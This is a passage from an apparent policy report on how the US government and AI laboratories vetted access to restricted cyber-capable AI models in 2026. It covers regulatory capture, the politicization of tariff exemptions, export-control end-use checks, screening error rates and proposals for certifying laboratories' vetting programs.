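| Trusted-access program | The laboratory favors big customers and investors, or keeps out rivals | Officials put private pressure on the laboratory |

Case-by-case approval is the easiest to politicize. The evidence is fairly good, although it comes from tariffs rather than AI. The risk of capture is harder to compare. Large companies can influence written criteria mainly during drafting, whereas a laboratory has a commercial interest in its decisions from the start.

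### How to tell capture from ordinary influence

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and benefit most from it. Keeping out new competitors is one of the most valuable things a government can do for them. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start up since 1938.

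Stigler also tested his theory on state limits on truck weights. In the early 1930s, railroads wanted these limits, especially where trucks competed with them on short journeys. Across 48 states, he found stricter limits where the average rail journey was shorter, and looser ones where farmers, another powerful group, owned many trucks.

A list of approved AI users also controls entry to a market, so a security company on the list has a reason to want it short.

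Stigler probably went too far in treating capture as the rule, as a commentary in ProMarket argues. His own evidence includes exceptions. Under oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%, because small companies had more influence in politics than in the market.

Carpenter and Moss (2013), in the *Introduction* to their book on regulatory capture, observe that people often blame capture when regulation disappoints them. The book sets a higher standard of proof. A critic should explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry pushed for this change and plausibly caused it. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this standard exceptionally demanding, since showing that companies got what they wanted isn't enough.

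Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, which makes a regulation less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it harmful overall. They suspect strong capture is much rarer.

In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging the public interest by the purpose of the statute that officials are applying. Critics of the June 2026 decisions had no statute on AI access, so they could compare Lutnick's list of partners only with the general aims of an executive order. Capture would therefore have been hard to prove even if it had happened.

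### Who got relief from tariffs

In 2018 the Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to exempt a product. The office published broad criteria, such as whether the importer could buy the product outside China, but it decided the requests alone and with little oversight.

Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, compared these decisions with records of political donations and lobbying. They could study only requests from publicly traded companies, about 7,000 of the 52,747. Officials approved 14.6% of those 7,000. An approval was worth about $51 million to the median company, judging by how its share price reacted.

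The study counted only donations from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed, so companies could not have made them to win exemptions. It also controlled for company size, industry, product type and the official criteria.

Companies that had given more to Republicans were more likely to win approval. An increase of one standard deviation in those donations raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points, to about 18.5%. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points, to about 11.2%. Lobbying also seemed to help, but that result was not statistically significant in some of the checks.

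The penalty for giving to Democrats is the strongest evidence of politicization. Knowing whom to call and explaining their problems well could account for Republican donors' better results, but not for the harm from donating to Democrats. However, companies do not donate at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the model missed. The study also covers only one administration, and the official criteria still mattered.

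The Commerce Department ran a separate exemption process for steel and aluminum tariffs. Fotak and colleagues found no link between donations and approval across 14,671 requests. They credit greater transparency and oversight by an inspector general. That explanation is plausible, but Commerce approved almost 89% of these requests, so a company had much less to gain from political favor.

Commerce's process had a different weakness, which was private contact between officials and interested companies. BIS, which later restricted Anthropic's models, made the final decisions, and American metal producers could object to requests for exemptions. *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019), from the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, examined more than 100 meetings and calls between officials and interested companies and found that nobody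 had made an official record of what they discussed. BIS had also changed an internal criterion within days of hearing from an objector, and the auditors found no sign that other companies knew about the conversation. At an objector's request, BIS reconsidered several exemptions it had already approved, though the auditors had no evidence that it reversed any.

A later audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), examined 115 requests for tariff exclusions that producers had opposed. In 47 of them, officials recommended refusal even though the producer had left out required information or given incomplete answers. In 67, they did not record how they had decided whether American supply was sufficient. One importer said it paid more than $40 million in tariffs on tin-coated steel while it was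 testing whether an American producer's version was good enough.

The China tariffs are therefore evidence of politicization, and the metal tariffs look more like weak capture. Officials running the metal tariffs were supposed to help American producers, so favoring them was partly the policy. But the rules required an objector to be able to make the product within eight weeks, and officials often took its word that it could.

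Access to AI models resembles tariff relief in that an official can lift a restriction for one applicant, the permission may be very valuable, and loose criteria make a refusal hard to challenge. But officials have a stronger reason to judge applicants for AI access on their merits, because a bad decision might lead to an attack that ends the official's career, whereas a bad tariff decision costs money.

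AI access is a better reward for a supporter than a tariff exemption was, because it goes to a named organization. A tariff exemption covered everyone who imported the same product, including the applicant's competitors. Favoritism would also be harder to detect. Researchers could study the tariff decisions because they had the requests and the results, but US officials have not published who asked to become a trusted partner in 2026 or who succeeded.

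### Amazon's warning

Amazon had several interests in what happened to Anthropic. It had invested $13 billion in the company and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business, develops competing models, and was one of the first members of Glasswing.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic after its researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to the paper's sources, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, and he did that day. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic the next evening.

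The calls are well reported, though mostly through anonymous sources. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials.

The claim that Amazon wanted to hurt a competitor is only an inference, and not a very convincing one. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so hurting Anthropic would also hurt that investment, and Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about every laboratory's frontier models. His call may not have been decisive, because Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

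A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had found flaws by asking the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

This evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. Companies did try to influence officials, but nobody has shown that they wanted a shutdown or that the shutdown was against the public interest. Still, Jassy could reach a cabinet secretary on the day he raised the problem, while a water company that needed Mythos could not. In a formal process, Amazon could have filed its report and declared its interests, and Anthropic could have replied before officials decided.

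### The dispute with the Pentagon

The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months before restricting Fable 5. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk, a label no American business had received before.

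The judges in Anthropic's two lawsuits over the label disagreed about the government's motives. Judge Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with the company after applying the label, which didn't fit a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

A D.C. Circuit majority sided with the Pentagon, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in its opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop the model from doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The government's lawyer had earlier argued that the main issue was trust, because Anthropic might impose new limits on military use (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

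Critics infer that the same hostility motivated the June letter, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

Some evidence supports a security motive. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations for Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, reportedly including the South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of Chinese ties. The officials involved were also different. Bessent had been working with Anthropic, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) cites a source who said people saw him as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. But an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its talks with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the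 White House to shut down* (2026).

Two weeks later officials also held back OpenAI, whose chief executive had just sat beside Trump at a summit. This makes it less likely that officials were simply acting on a grudge against Anthropic. They treated OpenAI more gently, making a request instead of giving an order, but OpenAI had not yet released its model and nobody had reported a way around the safeguards. The two cases differ too much to show whether political connections mattered.

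The administration implicitly denied that it was singling out Anthropic for political reasons. An official told Axios that other models had not reached Mythos's level of danger. Sacks wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and thought the company could easily fix the problem. Even the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which strongly criticizes the policy, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

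Politicization is therefore possible but unproven. The lack of published criteria also hurts officials who acted honestly. If they had published a threshold beforehand, they could have pointed to a test that Fable 5 failed, and critics would have had less reason to discuss the feud.

The Center for American Progress also worries about future lists of trusted partners. Officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that officials have done this, but the public would have no easy way to find out.

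### The framework that only large companies saw

A source told Fortune that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the August framework. Smaller laboratories and those that release open models feared that the framework would strengthen the biggest companies. Customers might prefer models that seemed to have government approval, and companies with open models did not know whether they could submit them.

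The Washington Examiner opinion article *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* accepts that the administration meant well but criticizes it for telling a few competitors the rules and leaving others to guess.

The private briefing is well documented, but the claim that it will entrench large companies is a prediction. The briefing partly fits Stigler's theory, because large companies had a chance to influence rules their competitors couldn't read. But the framework's main burden, the review before release, falls on the companies with the strongest closed models. Companies that are catching up, or that release open models, may face fewer delays.

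The administration responds that the framework is voluntary and concerns national security. That explains why it might brief the companies whose models the NSA would test, but not why a small laboratory that expects to reach the threshold next year can't read the conditions now.

### Who writes the criteria

Publishing criteria would solve that problem but create an opportunity for capture earlier, when the criteria are written. Legislators know little about AI security, so they would ask laboratories, security vendors and large customers what to require. These companies might sincerely recommend the practices they already follow.

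Compliance also costs small organizations more relative to their size. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that even useful rules can reduce competition. Large drug companies cope better than small ones with the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective, and many smaller American banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010. If, hypothetically, the security conditions for an AI model cost every user $100,000 a year, that would be 0.001% of revenue for a bank with $10 billion in revenue, but 5% for a water company with $2 million.

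In October 2025, Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In such a strategy, a leading laboratory frightens the public into supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

Anthropic could benefit from such rules, so the accusation is worth testing. But a company can sincerely warn about a danger and also profit from the response, and Mythos's hacking skills show that the danger was real. Congress had not passed any of the rules Anthropic wanted, so nobody could show that the company had moved federal law away from the public interest.

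Sacks's argument also applies less to criteria for users than to rules for developers. Strict conditions for users would leave Anthropic with fewer customers, so it would have a commercial reason to ask for looser ones. Approved users are more likely to want strict conditions. For example, a security vendor that already has access could argue that every applicant needs years of experience and an expensive audit, which would keep out new competitors.

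Drafters can reduce this risk by asking small hospitals and utilities what they could afford. They might succeed, because every legislator's district has many small organizations and, as the refiners' quotas show, small companies sometimes get generous treatment in politics. If they do succeed, the risk of capture moves to the details that officials settle later. BIS changed its internal criterion for metal tariffs without changing the published rules. An agency that vets AI users should therefore publish changes to its checklists as well as to its regulations.

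Written criteria offer better protection against politicization. Legislators usually don't know who will apply years later, so they can't easily target one company. They could still exclude a whole group they dislike, for example by barring organizations that receive foreign donations, which would affect many universities. Officials can also use vague wording to reward friends or, as with Nvidia's licenses, to demand a share of the revenue. But if the agency publishes its approvals, researchers can compare them with the criteria and with records of political donations.

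### Laboratories with their own interests

A laboratory may favor its investors as well as its biggest customers. Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and an early Glasswing partner. But Anthropic would have had good reason to include Amazon even if it were not an investor, because thousands of other organizations depend on its computing services.

A laboratory could also keep out its competitors. OpenAI sells cybersecurity products, so a start-up that applies to Daybreak may be planning to compete with it. There is no known case of OpenAI refusing an applicant for this reason, but refusals are private, so this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Anthropic's first partners included Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI models. This suggests Anthropic did not simply shut out its competitors, though protecting the world's software would have been hard without those two.

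Politics can affect a laboratory's choices too. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic quickly did so. News reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The government may have had good intelligence, but no law required it to explain itself to the telecommunications company, and the decision was formally Anthropic's.

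The June shutdown made such requests harder to refuse. A person familiar with the events told Axios that after the shutdown, companies "will not screw with the White House." A company can therefore carry out an official's political decision through its trusted-access program without the official signing it.

Applicants who can apply to another laboratory are protected from one company's commercial favoritism, but much less from political pressure, because an official can pressure all three laboratories.

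## Which design screens applicants most reliably?

Even a screener who faces no pressure and owes no favors will mistakenly admit some attackers and reject many more people who would have used the model for defense.

### A screen and a short list

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a model and 10 of them are attackers. If an agency's screen catches 80% of the attackers and wrongly refuses 5% of the other applicants, it stops 8 attackers, admits 2 and turns away about 500 legitimate users. If a minister instead picks 100 honest applicants by hand, no attackers get in, but 9,890 legitimate users are left out.

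The agency admits about 9,390 more legitimate users than the minister, and two more attackers. If access is worth $10,000 per legitimate user, the extra users produce about $94 million of benefit. The agency's screen is better if each extra attacker does less than about $47 million of damage. The agency's screen would probably be better for a model that helps with petty fraud, and the minister's list would be better for one that could black out a region.

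The break-even figure falls if a few defenders matter much more than the others. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program can protect millions of people by fixing one flaw. If the minister's 100 choices would produce half of the benefit, the agency's screen is better only if each attacker does less than about $22 million of damage. Anthropic made a similar bet in Project Glasswing by choosing partners whose software many people depend on.

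Delay also matters. The Commerce Department takes an average of 62 days to process an export license application, and a delay that long would use up a third of a six-month head start. If the agency took that long and the minister decided at once, the original break-even figure would drop from $47 million to about $31 million.

A short list can also make a screener look better than they are. A minister who picked 100 applicants at random would have a 90% chance of admitting no attackers. So if none of the 100 or so institutions on Lutnick's June list ever misuses Mythos 5, that will be little evidence that officials chose well.

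Attackers can also apply to several laboratories. If three laboratories each had an independent 80% chance of catching a given attacker, an attacker who applied to all three would get into at least one about 49% of the time. The real figure could be lower because the laboratories may catch the same forgeries.

### What each screener can see

Officials have intelligence reports, which can reveal links that an identity check would miss. The White House restricted Anthropic's models partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to one unnamed source in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). But it was unclear who the group was, how it had got in or how the White House knew. Secret information is also hard to correct, because officials can't easily show it to the applicant, who may have an innocent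 explanation. And intelligence agencies probably know much more about large telecommunications companies than about rural hospitals.

Specialists at a licensing office such as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can compare shipping data, past licenses and transactions to see whether an order makes sense for the buyer. Other departments can add what they know if BIS shows them the whole file, but federal auditors found that it had not always done so. Checking records works well for catching a false story, but it is a poor way to catch someone with a clean history who has decided to do harm. The FBI's checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens have the same weakness.

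A laboratory can watch what users do after it admits them, so it has the best chance of correcting a false approval. It can't discover a false refusal this way, because applicants it turns away leave no activity to study. A laboratory that learns only from its own logs will therefore tend to become stricter, unless refused applicants complain loudly enough.

### Inspecting buyers abroad

Export licensing has the most data on whether approved users follow the rules. The State Department inspects foreign buyers of American arms through its Blue Lantern program, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs end-use checks on buyers of dual-use goods.

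In a Blue Lantern check, the State Department sends questions to an American embassy, whose staff contact the buyer or its government and sometimes visit. Before the department issues a license, the staff confirm that the buyer is genuine and ordered the goods. After shipment, they confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as the license allows. GAO reports that in fiscal 2021 the department started checks on 281 of 19,125 authorizations and requests, or about 1.5%.

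The program has grown since then. In fiscal 2025, the department started more than 390 checks in 82 countries, up from 292 the year before, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did 1,840 checks in 73 countries that year, but only 54 of them before shipment, or roughly one for every 565 license applications. BIS therefore finds most problems after the goods have left, when it can punish the buyer but may not get the goods back, whereas a laboratory can at least switch off an account.

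BIS's annual report gives the number of checks but not the share with bad results. The best recent figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related mainly to Russia and Belarus.

| Program and fiscal year | Checks | Unfavorable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Lantern, 2021 | 256 | 30% | Not a rating it uses |
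| Blue Lantern, 2022 | 226 | 30% | Not a rating it uses |
| Blue Lantern, 2024 | 341 | More than a third | Not a rating it uses |
| Blue Lantern, 2025 | More than 350 | 27% | Not a rating it uses |
| BIS, Russia and Belarus, 2022–2023 | 676 | 6% | 14% |

The Blue Lantern rows count the checks that the State Department closed in each year.

The State Department's Blue Lantern program counts buyers who refuse to cooperate as "unfavorable", while BIS counts them as "unverified". BIS's unfavorable and unverified results add up to about 20%, which is a fairer comparison with Blue Lantern's 27%.

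An unfavorable result doesn't necessarily mean that anyone misused a weapon. The most common reason in 2025 was refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. Another 29 involved damaging information about the buyer or doubts about its reliability. In 20 cases the embassy could not confirm the order or delivery, and in nine it could not confirm that the buyer existed. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reports 67 unfavorable results for 2022, yet the State Department documented no diversions and only three unauthorized transfers that year.

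### Why these are not error rates

The State Department chooses cases because of warning signs, referrals from other officials or matches with its watch list of about 295,000 names, so these figures don't show that a quarter of all approved arms buyers are untrustworthy. According to Jensen, the department itself stresses that the checks are not random and that it aims them at the riskiest deals.

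Suppose an agency issues 10,000 licenses, inspects the 100 most suspicious buyers and finds 30 bad ones. If those are the only bad buyers, 0.3% of its approvals were mistakes. If another 270 bad buyers were never inspected, 3% were mistakes. The inspectors would report a 30% unfavorable rate in both cases.

Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. The Blue Lantern rate fell from more than a third in 2024 to 27% in 2025. Buyers may have improved, but the State Department also started about a third more checks, so it may have reached buyers who looked less suspicious. In South and Central Asia the rate rose from 16.7% to 50%, but the region accounted for only about 16 of the new checks, or 4%.

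An agency can also be bad at picking out suspicious cases. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight BIS specialists who selected the Russia and Belarus checks, and most did not know about or use the bureau's main guide to selecting them. One looked back up to 12 months for transactions, while another looked back five years. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand.

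BIS did not always act on what it found, either. Inspectors could not verify 94 buyers. Specialists left 15 of them off an internal watch list and took more than a year to add another 23. One company that was supposed to be in Hong Kong had no premises there and ignored requests for an inspection. The officer recommended putting it on BIS's public list of unverified companies, but nobody nominated it.

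BIS replied that the checks worked, since almost 20% of them had unfavorable results. It also pointed out that it had only 11 export control officers abroad and that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction. The results show that specialists can find doubtful buyers, but not how many they missed. The auditors concluded that BIS had no real ability to measure how much the checks improved compliance. Even with written criteria and a large inspection program, an AI licensing agency might not know how well it was screening.

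### Failures with restricted models

There is less evidence about access to AI models, and most of it comes from individual incidents. In April 2026, an unauthorized group used Claude Mythos Preview. According to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg, the group got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly been using the model since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems.

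Better vetting of Glasswing applicants would not have prevented this, because the group never applied. An official or agency choosing the partners would have had the same problem if the model had stayed on the same systems. The incident also weakens the argument that a laboratory will quickly notice misuse, because Anthropic apparently did not cut the group off for about two weeks, although harmless activity is harder to spot than an attack.

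SK Telecom is harder to count as a success or a failure because outsiders don't have the underlying evidence. US officials suspected the company, a Glasswing partner, of links to China. *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* reports that the company denied having any. Either Anthropic wrongly approved the company, or the officials pushed Anthropic into cutting off an honest user.

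Sometimes officials did not judge applicants individually. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The shortage, if real, had nothing to do with whether any of the 70 would misuse the model. For a company that wanted to fix its software, the result was the same as failing a background check. Security leaders who wanted the government to lift its June controls similarly argued that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

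### The nationality test

The nationality test in the June 12 order was the clearest screening failure. Hoefer (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably apply the test, so it refused everyone. In the invented example, that would mean refusing all 10,000 applicants to stop the 10 attackers.

An AI company can usually see an account, a payment method and an internet address, none of which proves citizenship. Hundreds of employees may use one company's account, and a program may send requests when nobody is at a keyboard. Even if Anthropic had collected a passport from every account holder, it would not have known who was using the account an hour later. It could have asked a few hundred organizations to certify their staff in advance, but Fable 5 was on sale to the public and the order took effect on a Friday evening.

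Two weeks later, officials exempted the foreign employees of the institutions on Lutnick's list, in effect trusting the employers instead of checking each person's nationality. The change did not help foreign organizations. Chatham House notes that Anthropic had offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it within days.

A criterion is therefore useful only if a laboratory can check it when it matters. Anthropic can check once, before it opens an account, that an applicant runs a hospital. But the June order required the laboratory to be right about a user's nationality on every request. A rule that users may attack only systems whose owners have agreed raises the same difficulty, because a request doesn't reliably show who owns the target, and an attack may succeed before an auditor checks the logs.

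### How to measure the errors

Nobody has published error rates for any of the three designs, so we can't say from evidence which one screens best. Better statistics on approvals and refusals would help, especially if they included reasons and waiting times, but they would not show which decisions were wrong.

Random audits would help with common problems such as shared passwords and unauthorized testing. If auditors inspected 300 randomly chosen users and found no violations, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of users were breaking the rules. Audits would be much less likely to find rare attackers. In the invented example, the agency admitted 2 attackers among almost 9,500 users. Auditors would have to examine more than three-quarters of those users to have a 95% chance of including at least one attacker, and they would still have to recognize the attacker.

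Fake applications would be a better test of false approvals. Federal auditors tried this with radioactive materials licensing and reported in 2016 that one of their three fictitious companies had obtained a license. If investigators sent 100 convincing fakes to a screener for AI access, they could estimate the share it caught to within about 8 percentage points. The estimate would apply only to impostors about as skilled as the investigators, so a foreign intelligence service might win approval more often.

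An independent panel could find false refusals by investigating a random sample of refused applicants more thoroughly than the original screener did. Researchers could compare the designs directly by giving officials, a licensing agency and a laboratory the same mixture of real and fake applications. They would also need to run some approved test accounts that behaved suspiciously and record how long the laboratory took to react, because otherwise the comparison would leave out the laboratory's main advantage.

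### Models that need no application

None of the three designs can screen people who download an open-weight model, because they don't have to apply to anyone. The developer can't revoke their access later and may never know who they are.

If the lag of 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in 2025 applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable model with similar skills would arrive between October 2026 and February 2027. This estimate is rough because the gap has since narrowed and open models may not repeat Mythos Preview's jump on the same schedule.

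Many of the best open models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Chatham House observes that some countries prefer China's open models to American technology. Their use in the United States is common enough to worry officials, who in 2025 considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Nobody can establish how many people use these models, because anyone can copy the files and run them privately.

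The White House's August framework does not restrict open models, but Axios reports that officials have considered trade restrictions and a public warning about Chinese models. These measures might discourage an American bank from using Chinese models, but they would do little to stop a criminal abroad who already has a copy.

A false approval can also make open models stronger, because an approved user could copy a restricted model's capabilities through distillation and release the result. Canceling the user's account would not remove the released model from circulation.

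Open models reduce both the harm from wrongly approving an attacker and the loss from wrongly refusing a defender, because each depends only on what the restricted model can do beyond the best open one. While the restricted model is far ahead, both the harm and the loss can be large, and careful vetting is worth the trouble. As the gap closes, strict vetting stops fewer attacks and may push some users toward open models, where no laboratory can see what they are doing. Once an open model is equally capable, attackers have no reason to apply, and most of the people still waiting for approval are honest.

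## Can the three designs be combined?

The three designs could be combined by using each for the cases it suits, or by requiring every applicant to pass all three. Requiring all three would increase wrongful refusals. If each design turned away 5% of honest applicants, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would turn away about 14%.

### One water utility, three routes

Suppose a regional water utility owned by the towns it serves wants to use a cyber model to find flaws in the software that runs its pumps. Its only security engineer is Canadian, and it hires an outside firm to test its defenses. Many of the steps this hypothetical utility would face are real.

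In the table, "documented" steps are ones that US officials or OpenAI took or published in 2026. "Borrowed" steps come from American export or pathogen rules, because no law on AI access exists, and "assumed" steps are guesses.

| | Commerce secretary | Agency under a statute | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The secretary signs, and other offices have some say (documented) | A committee from four departments votes (borrowed) | Company staff (documented) |
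| On what information | Whatever the laboratory and intelligence agencies supply (assumed) | An application, criminal records and agency files (borrowed) | A form, proof that the organization is real, and internal checks (documented) |
| How long it takes | Two weeks for the June list (documented); no limit next time (assumed) | 30 days, or about 67 if a department fights to the top (borrowed) | No published deadline (documented); perhaps days or weeks (assumed) |
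| What reasons it gives | No public ones in June (documented) | The condition that the utility failed (borrowed) | Support staff can't explain the checks (documented) |
| What happens after a refusal | The utility lobbies officials or the laboratory (assumed) | It appeals to an independent reviewer (assumed) | It tries again, if OpenAI allows that (documented) |

In June the utility would probably have needed Anthropic or a sympathetic official to propose it for the list. Trump's order directs officials to help local utilities get access where appropriate, but its text in the Federal Register gives the utility no right it could enforce in court. Once on the list, the utility could have let its Canadian engineer use Mythos 5, because Lutnick exempted listed institutions and "their foreign national employees". The passage Semafor published does not mention contractors.

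An agency's 30 days would start only when every department had the complete application, and would pause whenever the committee was waiting for the utility to answer a question. If the statute copied the pathogen rules, the engineer would also need a personal records check. Canadian citizenship would not disqualify the engineer, but American records might contain little about someone who had spent most of their career in Canada.

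OpenAI's route has the most steps on paper but may still be the quickest. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the utility submits a form, an identity-checking company called Persona verifies the organization, and OpenAI decides whether it is eligible. After approval, the utility's administrator must still switch on access for chosen users, which takes effect within about 15 minutes. OpenAI doesn't list nationality among the factors it considers. Anthropic at one point aimed to decide on applications to its own program within two business days.

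The contractor is the hardest part. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* lets a customer give access only to its "own personnel" and forbids sharing logins with third parties unless OpenAI agrees in writing. The testing firm can't apply for ordinary Daybreak access itself, because that access excludes security services that a company sells to others. It would have to join a separate program for security providers, which OpenAI expanded in August (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*).

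Government users get different terms, which let contractors use the model for approved work. The first question in OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* is whether the applicant is a government entity. A publicly owned utility might therefore be able to let its testing firm use the model while a privately owned one could not, even though the risk is the same.

OpenAI's contract also makes a customer pay for third-party claims if someone uses the customer's logins in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on liability don't apply. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. A private utility could face a bill far larger than its security budget if a criminal got hold of an engineer's password.

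### A general license for ordinary work

A general license would let everyone who meets stated conditions use a model without applying, much as license exceptions do for exporters.

Anthropic does something similar without a law. Anyone can use its generally available models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. Users need Anthropic's verification program only if the safeguards block more sensitive work, such as analyzing malware. The utility's engineer and its contractor could both start on the ordinary tasks the same day, without anyone checking passports or deciding who counts as staff.

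A model can't verify that a user meets the conditions of a general license. Anthropic's list of ordinary tasks includes finding vulnerabilities in the user's own source code, but a thief can paste in a stolen program and claim to have written it. A general license is therefore safe only if the model would give a dishonest user little help.

Toh and Jain assign a system to a tier by rating its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The most worrying rating decides the tier, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the lowest tier, where anonymous use is acceptable, by calling it educational.

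Daybreak Blue might be safe enough for a general license, which would open it to anyone who registered and accepted the conditions. In OpenAI's test, it barely raised GPT-5.6 Sol's compliance with advanced attack requests. The test covers only advanced requests, and OpenAI would have to repeat it for every new model. But a general license would let reviewers spend their time on the much smaller group that wants to build exploits.

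### Approving the vetting instead of each user

For that smaller group, the government could approve a laboratory's vetting program and leave the individual decisions to the laboratory. Officials would make three decisions, one each for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, instead of perhaps 100,000.

The model for this is the Validated End-User program, which BIS created in 2007. A supplier normally needs a license to send controlled goods to a buyer in China. Under the program, the government vets the buyer once, and suppliers can then ship listed goods to that buyer without individual licenses. Only buyers in China and India are eligible. In 2024 BIS extended the program to data centers, partly because of AI.

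Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy must agree unanimously to admit a buyer but can remove one by majority vote. The committee considers the buyer's record of using goods for proper purposes, its compliance with export rules and its ties to other companies. The buyer must also accept inspections.

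Approval covers only named facilities and named goods, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the list. A buyer that the committee turns down can still get goods under ordinary licenses. If the buyer has new information, it can also ask the same committee to reconsider, according to BIS's *Validated End-User Program FAQs*.

The program can save a lot of paperwork. When BIS removed three chip factories from it in 2025, the agency expected about 1,000 more license applications a year, roughly 3% of its total.

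Certifying a laboratory would go further than the Validated End-User program, in which officials still examine every buyer. Under a certified program, officials would examine only the laboratory and might never hear of the water utility. The government could follow the precedent more closely by approving the utility once, for use with any laboratory's model. That would spare honest applicants three sets of forms, but a single mistake would give an impostor access to all three companies' models.

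Certification can also become a formality if nobody can check the approved buyers. In 2008, more than a year after the program began, GAO found that Commerce had no finished procedures for inspecting them and no agreement with China specifically for those inspections. GAO advised suspending the program in China until Commerce had both. Commerce replied that it could inspect under a classified 2004 agreement, but GAO objected that this would bring back paperwork the program was supposed to remove. By then, only one of the three approved chipmakers had received any equipment through the program. GAO questioned whether Commerce could detect misuse but did not show that any had occurred.

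Aviation is a more troubling example. The Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that the agency had not fully understood the flight-control software involved. Congress later tightened the rules but still allowed the agency to delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees.

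A certifier of AI vetting would therefore need staff who could redo part of the work, using random audits, fake applications and suspicious test accounts. The AI laboratory should not be able to choose or pay these staff. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for the related task of testing the models. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The centers would advise, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. The same centers could also test vetting programs, although this extra stage would take time and money.

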